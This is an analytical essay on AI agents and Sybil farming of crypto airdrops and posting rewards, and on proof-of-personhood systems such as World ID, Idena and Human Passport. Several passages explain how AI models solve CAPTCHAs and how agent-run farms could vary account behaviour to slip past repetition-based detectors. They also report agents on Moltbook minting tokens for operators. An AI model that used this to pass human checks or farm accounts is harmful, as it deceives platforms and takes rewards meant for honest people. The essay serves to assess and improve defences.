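Checking how a visitor solves a CAPTCHA seems to be more effective than checking only the answer. *HLL* (Song, Su and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on ten types of CAPTCHA. The best, Claude Opus 4.6, solved 90% on clean pages and 79% on cluttered ones. A further test also required a plausible sequence of actions, such as a continuous drag instead of a jump to the right position. On the eight types that supported this check, Claude Opus 4.6 fell from 88% to 24%, and the best score, by Gemini 3.1 Pro, was 45%. I would not rely on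 this gap lasting, because stronger models have since replaced the tested models, which nobody had trained to imitate human movements. Models can learn that kind of skill from examples.

Idena, a blockchain that bases participation on being a person rather than on money or computing power, uses a different puzzle. It shows the same four pictures in two orders, and the participant picks the order that tells a story, so guessing is right 50% of the time. In *FLIP Reasoning Challenge*, Plesner, Kuzhagaliyev and Wattenhofer (2025) found that people chose correctly 95.3% of the time, compared with 77.9% for the best single model and 85.2% for a combination of 15 models.

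Idena grants "Verified" status at 75% correct and "Human" status at 92% over at least 24 puzzles. The best single model was already past the lower mark. If its mistakes were independent, it would have had about a 2% chance of reaching the higher mark in a run of 24 puzzles, and the combination about 11%. But someone with average human accuracy would have only a 69% chance, so Idena can't raise the mark much further without excluding honest people. The models tested, such as GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Pro, are now very old. Newer models probably do better, but there seems to be no published test of them on these puzzles. Better puzzles also would not have stopped the pools in which real people passed the test for somebody else.

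### How many accounts does a platform have to catch?

Suppose a platform catches a fraction *d* of a farm's accounts and doesn't pay them. The operator bears the cost *c* of every account but collects the reward *R* only from those that escape. Leaving fixed costs aside, farming pays as long as

(1 − *d*)*R* > *c*

To remove the profit, the platform therefore has to catch at least

*d* = 1 − *c*/*R*

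With a reward of $20 and a cost of $5 per account, the platform must catch 75% of fake accounts to keep farming from being profitable. If agents cut the cost to $0.50, it must catch 97.5%.

The classifier that Liu and colleagues trained on Binance's airdrop data caught 91.8% of the accounts labeled as Sybils. If we take that figure at face value, an operator would collect an average of $1.64 per account from a $20 reward. The operator would lose $3.36 per account if each one costs $5 to run, but make $1.14 if each costs $0.50. Without better detection, the platform would have to cut the reward to about $6 to make the $0.50 accounts unprofitable.

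A platform could also flag accounts on weaker evidence. That catches more Sybil accounts, but in an airdrop with 900,000 honest applicants, each extra percentage point in the false positive rate excludes another 9,000 people.

Agents can't eliminate every cost, so the required detection rate never rises above 1 − *b*/*R*, where *b* is the cost that remains when all labour is free and *R* is the reward. If the only remaining cost is a phone code and the reward is $20, the limit is 99.5% at the British price and about 75% at the Japanese price. Platforms that face agents would therefore do better to raise phone or capital costs than to make their puzzles harder, although honest users would bear those costs too.

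### Why varied behaviour is harder to detect

Agents may also lower the detection rate. Many detectors look for repetition across accounts. This works on a scripted farm because one program produces every account's history, so the accounts resemble each other more than strangers' accounts do. A script can add random delays and extra steps, but somebody has to write each variation in advance. An operator with agents can give each account a different goal and let the agent work out the steps.

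Liu and Zhu's measure compares the order of two accounts' activities, so small changes to one account's history can lower their similarity. Adding a loan to one of two otherwise identical histories lowered it to 0.5. If that account also swaps before it deposits, only two of its six pairs of activities still match, and the similarity falls to about 0.29. To catch both accounts, the platform has to lower its similarity threshold, which will also flag more honest users who happen to use the same services.

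Detecting bots by their text has the same problem. Jon Roozenbeek, who co-led the Cambridge study, notes that generative AI lets bots adapt their messages and tailor them to other accounts. A search for copied posts will miss differently worded posts that all promote the same token.

Farms run by agents still leave some traces, because every account has to do whatever the airdrop rewards before the deadline and needs money for fees. Graph detection should therefore lose less effectiveness than methods based on behaviour, but how much either loses is unknown. Bartnicki and Chudziak disguised histories by adding and reordering transactions according to set rules, which is a poor substitute for testing a detector against farming agents. Nobody seems to have published such a test.

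### The apps that paid people to post on X

Kaito was one of the largest "InfoFi" apps, which paid users in tokens for posting about crypto. Its Yaps programme ranked posters on leaderboards. The apps depended on X's API, which lets outside software exchange data with the platform.

On 15 January 2026 X banned apps that reward users for posting and cut off their access. The Block's *Kaito token plummets after X revises API policies* (2026) quotes X's head of product, Nikita Bier, who blamed the apps for a "tremendous amount of AI slop & reply spam". Kaito announced that it was closing Yaps and the leaderboards, and its token lost about 15%. Unchained (2026) reports that Xeet, a similar platform, also stopped its campaigns. The OECD's *X Bans AI-Driven InfoFi Apps After Spam Crisis, Causing Crypto Token Crash* adds that Cookie DAO closed its Snaps programme.

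Kaito first tried to filter out the spam. Its founder, Yu Hu, said the company had spent a year testing stricter eligibility rules, higher leaderboard thresholds, and filters based on social and blockchain activity, but low-quality posts and spam "largely remained across the broader crypto space". Hu partly blamed changes to X's algorithm and rival programmes, some of which had no thresholds. This is an informal account by someone with a business to defend, but it suggests that one platform's filters are of limited use if spammers can earn money from the same posts elsewhere. In Kaito's replacement product, brands choose creators who meet set criteria, so rewards are no longer open to everyone.

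Coverage of the ban often cited a figure of 7.75 million automated posts in a day. Spirkovski, in *X Bans InfoFi Apps as Kaito Sunsets Yaps, Pivots to Creator Platform*, wrote that the analytics company CryptoQuant had attributed this spike to InfoFi activity. The figure comes from a post by CryptoQuant's founder, Ki Young Ju, on 10 January, five days before the ban. Live Bitcoin News' *CryptoQuant founder calls out X for targeting crypto content over bots* (2026) reproduces it: "Bots generated 7,754,367 posts yesterday, up 1,224%." In the post, Ju complained that X suppressed crypto posts instead of improving its bot detection, and he didn't mention reward apps.

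The figure should not be used as a measure of farming. It isn't even clear that it counts bots. Live Bitcoin News says it counts posts containing crypto keywords, and MEXC's *CryptoQuant CEO Slams X Platform Over Bot Spam Crisis* (2026) likewise says that CryptoQuant's Radar tool detected 7.75 million "crypto-related posts". If that is right, the total includes everything that real people wrote about crypto that day. The stated increase implies a normal daily total of about 586,000 posts. Kaito had been running its programme for at least a year, so the programme alone can't explain a thirteenfold jump. Spirkovski reports that Kaito's community had 157,000 members, who would each have had to post 49 times that day to produce the whole total.

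Bier's statement also doesn't show how many operators were involved. Thousands of people each using a chatbot to post from one account would have produced the same kind of spam without it being a Sybil attack.

In September 2026, X sued two users in London over its scheme for sharing revenue with creators (Torpey, 2026, *Elon Musk's X Sues Bitcoin Account Network*). X alleges that six linked accounts collected at least £207,384 from the scheme, helped by other accounts that liked and reposted their posts. If so, that is about £35,000 per account, and this kind of farming can pay well without thousands of accounts. As evidence that the accounts were linked, X says they shared devices and posted near-identical text within minutes of each other, once within 11 seconds. No court has tested the allegations. Before suing, X had replaced the scheme with one that pays for a narrower range of original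 work.

### Minting tokens on Moltbook

The largest documented case of token farming through agent accounts is on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. *The Platform Is Mostly Not a Platform* (Ayan, 2026) covers 2.19 million posts from Moltbook's first two months. Of these, 62.8% were token transactions, mostly under a protocol called MBC-20 that outside developers brought to the site. To mint tokens, an agent posts a short line of code with the token's name and an amount. A separate program reads the posts and credits the tokens to the agent, which can later claim them on a blockchain if it has linked a wallet.

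About 116,000 agents posted such transactions, and few ever joined a conversation. On the busiest day, 9 February, transactions made up 96% of the 371,221 posts. Because the protocol rewards each post, an operator gains from extra accounts only if something limits how much one account can post.

Some operators evidently did use many accounts. In *Agents in the Wild*, Zhang, Mei and colleagues (2026) studied the first nine days and found one minting message posted 2,411 times under 136 names, as well as a group of 141 accounts with numbered variants of the same name. They found some sign of coordination, such as similar names, simultaneous activity or duplicate posts, in 13.7% of agents. That share is a rough guide at best, because unrelated owners who gave their agents the same minting instructions would also produce duplicate posts. A long series of numbered names is harder to explain innocently.

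The accounts may not all have been agents. According to *OpenClaw AI Agents as Informal Learners at Moltbook* (2026), registration required an API key, but linking the account to a human was optional. The site's homepage showed a count of more than 2.8 million agents, while Ayan found that 175,036 had ever posted or commented. Ayan could not tell which accounts ran on their own and which had a person directing or operating them. A simple script could have posted the minting messages without an AI model.

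Some evidence suggests that people are behind the activity. Ayan says that operators configured their agents to take part in minting. Zhang, Mei and colleagues found that posting peaked during business hours in North America and Europe, and inferred that people ran most of the agents interactively. Scheduled tasks could produce the same pattern, but somebody would still have had to schedule them.

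### Were any of these farms autonomous?

A farm is scripted if software repeats steps that a person fixed in advance. It is AI-assisted if a person runs the operation and uses a model to write posts or solve tests. It would be autonomous only if an agent found a reward programme, decided how to exploit it and managed the accounts without a person directing each stage.

| Case | Grade | Evidence | What is missing |
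|---|---|---|---|
| ROBO airdrop, 2026 | Probably scripted | Near-identical amounts, activity and timing | Any record of the software |
| Reward apps on X, 2026 | AI-assisted | Bier's description of the spam | The number of operators and the share of posts that AI wrote |
| X's revenue-sharing scheme, 2023–2026 | Scripted or manual | Copied posts and shared devices, according to X | A court ruling, and how the operators produced the posts |
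| Minting on Moltbook, 2026 | Mostly scripted, partly through agents | Identical messages and operators' instructions | Which accounts were really agents, and whether minting made a profit |

There is no good evidence of autonomous farming in any of these cases, but it may have gone undetected. Investigators found three of the four farms or networks through repetition, so a farm whose agents behaved differently from one another would be less likely to appear in the table. To identify an autonomous farm with confidence, investigators would need the agents' instructions and activity logs, which operators and model suppliers normally hold.

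## How does a platform check that an account belongs to a unique person?

Proof of personhood requires a separate human for every account, because agents can solve puzzles and write believable posts but can't increase the number of people. It has to establish that an applicant is a real person and that the same person has not already enrolled under another name, and the second is much harder to establish.

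A prominent example is World ID, from Sam Altman's project World (formerly Worldcoin). It tells people apart by the iris, the coloured ring around the pupil. *Clear Human Web* (Porcelli, 2026) cites World's own count of about 18 million verified people.

### Enrolling at an Orb

WorldDAO's *Worldcoin Protocol*, a copy of an older World technical paper, describes how someone enrols:

1. The applicant installs an app, which generates a private key from random bytes. It then runs those bytes through a hash function to get a public key. A hash function turns an input into a number from which nobody can practically work out the input.
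2. The applicant goes to an Orb, a camera device that World designed for this purpose, and shows it a QR code from the app.
3. The Orb checks that it is looking at a live human (the liveness check) and photographs both irises.
4. The Orb converts the photographs into an iris code, a string of bits. It signs a message containing this code and the applicant's public key. The photographs stay on the Orb unless the applicant agrees to share them.
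5. A separate service confirms that a trusted Orb signed the message. It then compares the iris code with the codes of everyone who has enrolled before.
6. If no earlier code is too similar, World adds the public key to a public list on the Ethereum blockchain. It adds keys in batches because a single entry could cost more than $100 in fees.

To make the iris code, the software measures the texture of the iris at many points and several scales. It records the position of the light and dark patterns but not their strength, so changes in lighting have little effect. The system compares two codes by their Hamming distance, the fraction of bits that differ. Unrelated irises have a distance of about 0.5, since any two bits agree half the time by chance. WorldDAO's *Biometrics* demonstrates that an iris image with so much added noise that its texture was unrecognisable still had a distance below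 0.2 from the original. The system therefore needs a cut-off between these values, below which it treats two codes as coming from the same person. A higher cut-off catches more people who enrol twice but also rejects more newcomers whose irises happen to resemble somebody else's.

World originally kept the codes in a database on a central server, according to *Large-Scale MPC* (2024). It now uses multi-party computation, in which several organisations jointly calculate a result from data that none of them can read alone. Crowdfund Insider's *World ID Privacy and Performance Now Enhanced with AMPC* (2025) lists the participants as the company Nethermind, two universities in Germany and South Korea, and a centre at UC Berkeley. The system reveals only whether a code matched, according to Biometric Update. World says the system can make up to 50 million comparisons per second, so checking a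 newcomer against 18 million people should take less than a second.

Many people with a World ID have never been to an Orb. In April 2025 there were 26.1 million World IDs but only 12.35 million verified people, according to Protos' *Over half of World ID holders haven't scanned their eyeballs*. EconoTimes' *World Opens Its Identity App for Downloads in More Than 150 Countries* reported in October 2026 that World's app also offers a "Proof of Presence" based on a quick phone check, and proofs of age or nationality based on government credentials. A platform that wants to pay each person once has to ask for "Proof of Human", which still requires an Orb.

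### How a platform recognises a second claim

To claim a reward, a user has to show that they own one of the keys on the public list. They could simply sign the claim with that key, but then anyone could link their activity across every platform that uses World ID. The app instead creates a zero-knowledge proof, which convinces the platform that a statement is true without revealing anything else. WorldDAO lists three things that it proves:

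- The user knows the private key that belongs to some public key.
- That public key is on the list.
- The user has calculated the nullifier correctly.

A nullifier is a value, fixed for each person and application, that exposes a second claim without revealing who made it. In the version that WorldDAO describes, it is

nullifier = *H*(private key, context)

where *H* is a hash function and the context identifies the application and the action, such as claiming a particular airdrop. The platform keeps a list of the nullifiers it has received and rejects any claim that repeats one.

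Suppose Alice claims an airdrop and her app computes the nullifier 7f3 from her private key and the context. If she tries again from another wallet, she gets 7f3 again because both inputs are the same. The platform can see that somebody has tried to claim twice, but not that it was Alice. She can't make up another value because the proof would fail. For a different airdrop her nullifier might be c90, and the two projects can't tell from the nullifiers that both claims came from the same person. They could still link the claims if she has both rewards sent to the same address.

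The platform's choice of context determines how often a person can claim. If the context includes the current month, everyone can claim once a month. IPTF, a group within the Ethereum project, warns that too broad a context lets services link a person's activity, while too narrow a context no longer limits repeat claims. For example, if a platform included the wallet address in the context, each new wallet would produce a new nullifier, and a person could claim again by switching wallets.

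Replacing a lost key can also give a person a second chance to claim every reward, because in the original formula a new private key produces new nullifiers. World's April 2026 redesign, announced through Business Wire, lets users replace and recover keys. World ID's current code includes *world-id-primitives 0.8.0*, which defines the nullifier in terms of the user, the platform and the action. To prevent second claims, whatever represents the user in that calculation has to stay the same when the keys change.

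A valid proof shows that whoever made it had access to an enrolled person's key, which that person may have rented out or given to an agent. It therefore doesn't assure the developer that a verified human initiated the transaction, as WorldDAO says it does. The proof also depends on World to keep false entries off the list. In the version WorldDAO describes, the Ethereum program checks that new keys come from World's sign-up service but doesn't itself check the Orb's signature. World is therefore a trusted authority in Douceur's sense, even though the list is on a public blockchain.

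### Why uniqueness is harder than recognition

A phone that recognises its owner compares a new scan with one stored scan. A uniqueness check has to compare a newcomer with all *N* people who have already enrolled, and each comparison is another chance of a mistake. If two different people match with probability *p*, a newcomer will have *Np* false matches on average. The probability of at least one is

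1 − (1 − *p*)ᴺ

WorldDAO describes the performance of World's algorithm as close to that of a system reported by John Daugman, a pioneer of iris recognition. That system had a false match rate of 1.1 × 10⁻⁷ for a single eye, or about one in nine million. This would be excellent for unlocking a phone. But World had about 17.9 million sign-ups by April 2026, according to Axios' *Sam Altman's "proof of human" company pushes into mainstream services* (2026). If all of them had enrolled at an Orb, which is consistent with Porcelli's figure, a newcomer would have

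17,900,000 × 0.00000011 ≈ 2

false matches on average. About 86% of honest newcomers would match at least one stranger, and the system would turn them away.

WorldDAO concludes that a system for billions of people has to require a match on both eyes. If errors in the two eyes are independent, this squares the false match rate, to about 1.2 × 10⁻¹⁴. But it also makes enrolling twice easier, because a cheat gets through if the system fails to recognise either eye. Daugman's system failed to recognise the same eye with probability 0.00014. With these figures, the three possible rules compare as follows:

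| The system reports a match if | Honest newcomers wrongly rejected | Repeat enrolments wrongly accepted |
|---|---|---|
| one eye matches, and only one is scanned | 86% | 1 in 7,100 |
| either eye matches | 98% | 1 in 51 million |
| both eyes match | 1 in 4.6 million | 1 in 3,600 |

More honest people are rejected as enrolment grows, but a cheat's chance of success doesn't change, because cheats are caught only when a new scan matches their own earlier one. If all 17.9 million people tried to enrol a second time, about 5,000 would succeed under the both-eyes rule. That is one success in 3,600 visits to an Orb, a very inefficient way for an operator to get extra accounts. Cheats may succeed more often than this, because someone who wants to avoid a match has no reason to cooperate with the scan.

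These results depend heavily on false matches in the two eyes being independent. Suppose that when one eye falsely matches a stranger's, the other also matches one time in 10,000. The both-eyes rule would then reject about one honest newcomer in 5,000, nearly a thousand times as many as in the table. The error rates are old and come from Daugman's work, so they are only a rough guide to how the Orbs perform today.

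A stricter cut-off would not solve the problem either. WorldDAO also cites a system from the Japanese company NEC with a false match rate of one in 100 million, but that system failed to recognise the same eye 4.5% of the time. Under the rule that both eyes must match, nearly 9% of repeat enrolments would get through.

### What matching can't catch

The error rates come from comparing real irises, so they don't cover fake eyes. WorldDAO acknowledges that how often the system wrongly accepts people depends largely on how well it detects attempts to fool the sensor. Fake eyes are a more serious risk than matching errors. An artificial eye with an invented pattern would pass the uniqueness check because it doesn't resemble anybody's. Only the liveness check could stop it, so an operator who could reliably fool that check could enrol one false person after another.

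The Orb's signature carries a similar risk. Someone who extracted an Orb's signing key could submit invented codes without scanning an eye, until World stopped trusting that device. The number of false people on the list therefore depends mainly on how secure the Orbs are, which can't be estimated from matching rates.

### What a forger needs to beat other methods

Other systems require different evidence of personhood. The table compares what an operator has to obtain for each extra account and how much of it AI could supply.

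| Method | Example | What a forger needs | How AI could help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iris scan | World ID | Another person, or a fake eye that passes the liveness check | Little |
| Document and selfie | Many online services | Images of a document and a matching face | A lot |
| Signed government credential | EU identity wallet | Somebody else's wallet, or a dishonest issuer | Little |
| Vouching | BrightID, Proof of Humanity | Members who will confirm a false applicant | It can produce videos and conversation, but the members still have to be persuaded |
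| Simultaneous tests | Idena, Humanity | Another participant at the same moment | A lot with puzzles, perhaps also with live video |
| Combined credentials | Human Passport | The cheapest set that reaches the required score | It depends on the credentials |

**Government documents.** A platform can ask for a photograph of an identity card and a selfie. The 2024 paper *Personhood credentials* warns that AI can produce a realistic selfie of anyone holding what looks like their driving licence. Criminals can also buy photographs of real people holding up their passports. Checks against official American driving licence records help, but they don't compare the selfie with the photograph on file.

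A credential digitally signed by a government is much harder to fake. EU law requires every member state to offer residents a digital identity wallet with identification data that is unique within that state. Porcelli proposes that a person show this data to a single issuer and receive a limited number of anonymous tokens to use on websites. Each person could then appear as at most *k* visitors on a site within a set period. This limit requires a wallet that restricts each person to one pseudonym at the issuer, and no such wallet is available yet. Since the data only has to be unique within one member state, someone who qualifies for wallets in two countries might also get two sets of tokens.

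**Vouching.** *Who Watches the Watchmen?* (Siddarth, Ivliev and colleagues, 2020) reviews systems in which participants verify one another without relying on a government or company. In one of these, BrightID, users confirm people they know as real over video calls, and can also meet other members at scheduled verification parties. According to BlockEden.xyz, each application sets how many connections a user needs, and these must come from different groups.

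An operator's accounts can confirm one another, but they form a cluster with few links to anyone else. The operator needs to win the trust of honest members to make the accounts look real. This makes BrightID harder to fool than a system that only counts vouches, but it could also exclude honest friends who know nobody else, as could Hop's rule for removing small isolated groups.

Proof of Humanity asks applicants to publish a video of themselves and pay a deposit. An existing member vouches for them, and others can challenge the application before it is accepted. Challengers can look for the same face in two videos, but this won't expose an AI-generated person, and *Personhood credentials* reports that AI can already make realistic videos of people who don't exist. A forger's main obstacle is then finding a member to vouch for the fake applicant.

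**Simultaneous tests.** Idena makes all participants solve picture puzzles at the same time. This meets Douceur's condition for such tests, but it doesn't stop people from handing over their accounts afterwards. *The Silent Strings of Proof of Personhood* (Ohlhaver and Nikulin, 2024) found that 23 entities controlled about 40% of Idena's accounts by May 2022.

Humanity, an experimental system for the Polkadot blockchain, replaces the puzzles with a weekly game. The software randomly assigns players to groups of six for two rounds (Thiolliere, 2026, *How Polkadot Proof of Personhood Works*). Each player in turn invents a gesture for the other five to copy, and everyone then approves or rejects the others. A player counts as having attended if their approvals outweigh their rejections, with votes weighted by whether the voter is already a recognised member.

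Recognition takes many weeks. A player earns one point for the first game in a streak, two for the second, three for the third, and so on, so ten weeks without a break give 55 points. A player who misses the sixth week loses a point and starts a new streak, finishing the ten weeks with 24. Because the games all take place at the same time, it is hard for one person to keep up streaks on many accounts by hand.

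An operator with enough accounts could have them approve one another. Suppose all votes count equally and honest players always reject a false participant. If the operator controls 10% of the players, a false participant wins a majority of its ten votes in about one game in 6,800. At 40%, it does so in about one game in six. The system is therefore weakest when it has few honest members. AI that could copy gestures convincingly in live video would be a more direct threat, since honest players would approve it. Thiolliere says the design still needs simulations and tests by attackers.

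### Adding up weaker evidence

Human Passport combines several kinds of evidence into a score, such as social media accounts, blockchain activity, a phone number, government credentials, biometric checks and vouching. Human Passport's *Proof of Personhood Explained* presents this as a way to include people who lack a particular document or device. It says that if one signal is compromised, the rest still hold, but acknowledges that each can be gamed separately.

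Whether the rest still hold depends on the score that a platform requires. Suppose it accepts these credentials, with invented points and prices:

| Credential | Points | Cost to a forger |
|---|---|---|
| Government credential | 15 | $40.00 |
| Established social media account | 10 | $3.00 |
| Blockchain activity | 10 | $2.00 |
| Phone number | 5 | $0.30 |

Letting users choose which credentials to present helps honest people qualify, but it also lets a forger choose the cheapest combination. If the platform requires 20 points, a forger needs only the social media account and the blockchain activity, which together cost $5, and can skip the government credential, which is hard to fake. At 25 points the price is still only $5.30. At 30 points the forger has to obtain the government credential, and the price jumps to $42.30. But honest people without a government credential can then no longer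 qualify, because the other three credentials add up to only 25 points.

Story Protocol used Human Passport to screen the recipients of its airdrop. Human Passport's *Identity Is the Next Battleground for Web3* (2026) says this protected millions in potential value and greatly reduced bot participation. It gives no error rates or method for the estimate, so this is weak evidence that the score works. A more convincing advantage is that users can learn the requirements in advance and add credentials if their score is too low. The company contrasts this with Monad's airdrop, where users complained about unclear criteria and exclusions.

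### What the cryptography guarantees

*A Cryptographic Framework for Proof of Personhood* (Choudhuri, Garg and colleagues, 2026) formally defines the goals of a proof-of-personhood system. It uses two kinds of credential. Trusted authorities issue personhood credentials, which attest that the holder is unique and may include basic attributes such as age. Individuals issue relationship credentials to one another as evidence of reputation and real-world contact.

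Choudhuri and colleagues define security using "ideal functionalities". An ideal functionality is an imaginary, perfectly trustworthy party that does the whole job, and a real protocol is secure if an attacker can do no more against it than against this party. They formalise properties including resistance to Sybil attacks, authenticated personhood and unlinkability (nobody can connect one person's activities in different contexts). They then construct protocols with these properties by combining the credentials with zero-knowledge proofs.

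The guarantee of uniqueness still depends on the issuer. If an authority mistakenly gives one person two personhood credentials, both are genuine, and the mistake can't be detected mathematically. Porcelli points out that this line of work doesn't specify who the trusted issuer is and has not led to a deployment.

Uniqueness is also harder to check when a platform accepts credentials from several issuers. *Personhood credentials* requires only that each issuer give a person one credential. LF Decentralized Trust's *Proof of Personhood in Action* likewise says that a personhood credential confirms uniqueness within the issuer's own ecosystem, such as a company or university. If a platform accepts credentials from five issuers and can't link them, one person could open five accounts and, at $20 per account, collect $100 without forging anything. Relying on one issuer avoids this but excludes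 everyone whom that issuer can't or won't enrol.

Even a single government issuer may not give each person one permanent identifier. *Proof-of-Uniqueness* (Vozda, Peresini and colleagues, 2026) describes a prototype that derives a nullifier from an identifier in a signed credential. Several computers calculate the nullifier together using a secret key, without seeing the identifier. A plain hash would be unsafe if the identifier were an ordinary identity number, because anyone could hash every possible number and work out whose nullifier was whose. The prototype correctly rejected a repeated claim, but it guarantees one account per person only if the issuer gives everyone a single identifier that never changes. If the identifier were a passport number, someone who renewed their passport could enrol again with the new number.

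## What happens when verified people rent out their accounts?

A uniqueness check establishes who enrolled, but not who controls the account afterwards. In account renting, a verified person lets someone else use their account, usually for pay. The most detailed record of this comes from Idena, the blockchain that requires participants to solve picture puzzles at the same time.

### How Idena tried to keep each person to one account

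Idena launched in August 2019 to give every person one vote and one reward. As Ohlhaver and Nikulin describe it, participants logged on at a fixed hour every one to three weeks and had two minutes to solve six puzzles. An account needed four of these ceremonies to reach full "human" status. Anecdotally, a few quick people may have kept up two accounts, or very rarely three.

Accounts earned tokens by passing the ceremonies and by running a node, a computer that helps maintain the blockchain. From January 2020 to May 2022, the reward per account ranged from $1.60 to $98 per period, with a median of $14. Towards the end, as the token's price fell, the reward was roughly $2 to $14.

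To discourage people from selling their accounts, Idena locked 20% of these earnings as a stake. Anyone with the account's private key could withdraw the stake, but the account then lost its verified status. A seller could therefore keep a copy of the key, take the buyer's money and withdraw the stake, leaving the buyer with a worthless account. The longer an account had been earning, the more a seller could gain this way. The buyer would also have to keep passing ceremonies, because an account that repeatedly missed or failed them lost its status and stake.

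### How operators got round the test

These rules seemed to discourage sales, but operators found they could run the accounts themselves and pay people to keep taking the test. In Idena's first 18 months, groups of accounts began sending their rewards to the same address at the same time, and the money went on to exchanges. Altered versions of Idena's software hid the private key from the person taking the test. In December 2020, a Russian operator told Idena's team about a "human pool" of more than 500 people, who were paid in local currency to take the test or find others to take it.

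Filtering out bots did not help, because Idena checked for a real person for only two minutes every few weeks, and every account had one then. The rest of the time, the operator held the keys and could run hundreds of accounts with ordinary software.

Ohlhaver and Nikulin estimate the median hourly wage at $0.72 in Indonesia and $2.18 in Russia, where two of the largest operators worked. A ceremony took about 15 minutes including preparation, so paying a participant at these wages would cost $0.18 in Indonesia or $0.55 in Russia, compared with a median reward of $14. Operators probably paid more, since few people would turn up at a fixed hour for 18 cents, but their actual payments are unknown.

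Participants could have collected the whole reward themselves, but many may not have known it existed. Those who knew had to keep a node running, update its software and exchange tokens for local currency. Operators argued that they were providing a service, and that some participants came back to them even after learning how Idena worked. Idena added watermarks to the test page to alert participants, but the pools kept growing.

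In March 2021 Idena decided to make the pools visible instead of fighting them. Under a new rule called delegation, many accounts could share one node, and participants could join a pool without giving its operator their private keys. In return, the whole pool had only one vote. Delegation also made pools cheaper to run. Ohlhaver and Nikulin write the operator's profit as

before delegation: *P* = *a*(*c* + *m* − *t* − *n*)

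after delegation: *P* = *a*(*c* + *m* − *t*) − *n*

where *a* is the number of accounts, *c* and *m* are each account's rewards from ceremonies and from the node, *t* is the cost of a participant's time and *n* is the cost of a node. Suppose an operator has 500 accounts that each earn $14 per period, pays each participant $2 and spends $3 on a node. Delegation raises the profit from $4,500 to $5,997.

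Between June 2021 and May 2022, pools with more than 15 accounts grew from 22% to 61% of the network, which peaked at 15,778 accounts in April 2022. On 7 May the network looked like this:

| Type of account | Share of accounts | Share of rewards | Share of votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solo | 27% | 18% | 89% |
| In small pools | 12% | 12% | 9% |
| In pools of more than 15 | 61% | 70% | 2% |

Idena's large pools received most of the money but had almost no votes, because their operators had given up votes to save on nodes. An operator could have regained votes by splitting up a pool, but this would have taken three periods, and apparently none tried. Solo participants later used their majority of votes to change the reward formula. The voting rule therefore held up much better than the rewards, although some of the "solo" accounts may have belonged to operators.

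### How certain is it that a few operators were in control?

Ohlhaver and Nikulin examined all 31 pools that had ever had more than 100 accounts. They looked for signs that the operators were using the participants' private keys:

- Accounts joined or left the pool at the same time or one straight after another.
- Accounts sent the operator money that they had earned before joining.
- When an account closed, its stake went to the operator.
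- The operator kept the rewards, often sending them to an exchange.

All 31 pools showed these signs, with minor exceptions. The researchers counted pools that had sent money to each other as one entity, which gave the 23 entities that controlled at least 40% of accounts in May 2022. These made up less than 0.6% of the separate entities on the network but controlled the distribution of about 48% of rewards. Three of them controlled about 19% of accounts and 24% of rewards.

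The Russian and Indonesian operators, who controlled about 14% of all accounts, openly said they paid participants. Their admissions therefore support about a third of the 40% figure, and the rest depends on transaction patterns. These patterns are good evidence that operators held the keys, because hundreds of independent people are unlikely to close their accounts one right after another. They are weaker evidence that two pools had the same owner, since separate businesses also pay each other. Concentration could also have been higher than reported, because one operator could have run several pools that never exchanged money, and because the researchers did not examine 84 mid-sized pools that held another 21.5% of accounts.

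Ohlhaver and Nikulin also conclude that most participants in these pools were "puppets" who did not understand what their keys were for. They base this partly on finding no advertising for key-holding services and no complaints or lawsuits from participants. But satisfied customers would not have complained either. For a platform that pays rewards, these are Sybil accounts whether or not the participants understood the arrangement, because the operator held the keys and kept the rewards.

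Nikulin, who founded Idena, and Paula Berman, the study's third author, both hold Idena's token. Ohlhaver does not. The main finding reflects badly on Idena's original design, and anyone can check the transactions on the public ledger, so the conflict of interest probably did not lead to exaggeration. The conflict matters more for the claim that no bots got through, which has less evidence behind it.

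### Sale, rent, coercion and pooling

People can give up control of a verified account in several ways:

| Arrangement | What the verified person does | Who controls the account |
|---|---|---|
| Sale | Hands over the account once, for a single payment | The buyer |
| Rent | Keeps passing the checks, for regular payment | The operator |
| Coercion | Passes the checks under pressure, perhaps for nothing | The operator |
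| Voluntary pooling | Shares the work and the rewards with people they trust | The group, or an operator who answers to it |

The ledger does not show which of these is happening. If one member of a family runs everyone's accounts, the transfers look like those of a small farm. An Egyptian pool that peaked at 100 accounts was particularly confusing. Some of its money went back to individual accounts, as it would in a genuine service, but its operator had shared a video of children taking part. It is unclear whether anyone paid the children or whether they thought it was a game.

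Voluntary pooling can also become exploitative if the operator holds the keys and participants have no way to demand their share. Operators risk theft too. One complained of it after a participant apparently obtained the key to an account and took the stake and some of the pool's rewards.

### Have people sold or rented World IDs?

The public evidence about World mostly concerns sales rather than rentals. In May 2023, people in China, where World was not available, were buying IDs from Cambodia and Africa for as little as $30, according to The Block's *Sam Altman’s Worldcoin rolls out fresh measures to combat black market* (2023). The sellers had their eyes scanned, but the IDs went to someone else's app. The company acknowledged "a few hundred instances" among more than 1.7 million sign-ups, or about 0.02%, counting only the cases it noticed.

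In August 2024, Singapore police arrested five people suspected of trading in Worldcoin accounts. According to the Singapore Police Force's *Four Men And One Woman Arrested For Suspected Involvement* (2024), three allegedly recruited people to enrol and then paid them cash to take over their accounts, and the other two allegedly helped pass accounts on. Police seized more than 200 phones. The group may have needed one for each account, because a World ID was then tied to the phone used for enrolment, according to Mobile ID World's *World Ships World ID 4.0 App With Zoom, DocuSign Integrations*. A month later, the number of people under investigation had risen to seven, The Star reported in *Seven under Singapore police probe for allegedly buying and selling Worldcoin accounts* (2024). The company behind Worldcoin told DL News that none of them were affiliated with it.

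The trade may have continued. Basu (2026) reports in *Sam Altman's Crypto Project Worldcoin In Hot Water* that in April 2026 the crypto investigator ZachXBT alleged there was a black market in verified accounts. There seems to be no reliable estimate of its size.

World itself gives people tokens for enrolling. By the company's count, at least 400,000 residents of São Paulo had their irises scanned between November 2024 and February 2025. One of them, 51-year-old Débora, told Global Voices (*‘I sold my iris; now what?’*, 2025) that it seemed a good way to start investing in cryptocurrencies. People who enrol this way keep their World IDs, so they are not selling or renting out their accounts. But their enrolment suggests that many people will verify their identity for some cryptocurrency, and an operator could make them a similar offer.

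### What do the countermeasures stop?

WorldDAO's *Solving PoP at Scale* says that a proof of personhood should be "personbound", meaning hard to sell, steal or lose. World has tried or proposed several ways to achieve this:

| Measure | What it makes harder | What gets past it |
|---|---|---|
| Changing QR codes at enrolment | Using a saved picture of a buyer's code at the Orb | A handover after enrolment |
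| Selfie check on the phone | Using a bought or stolen account without its owner | An owner who takes the selfie for an operator |
| Iris check at an Orb | The same, with stronger protection against fakes | An owner who makes the trip for an operator |
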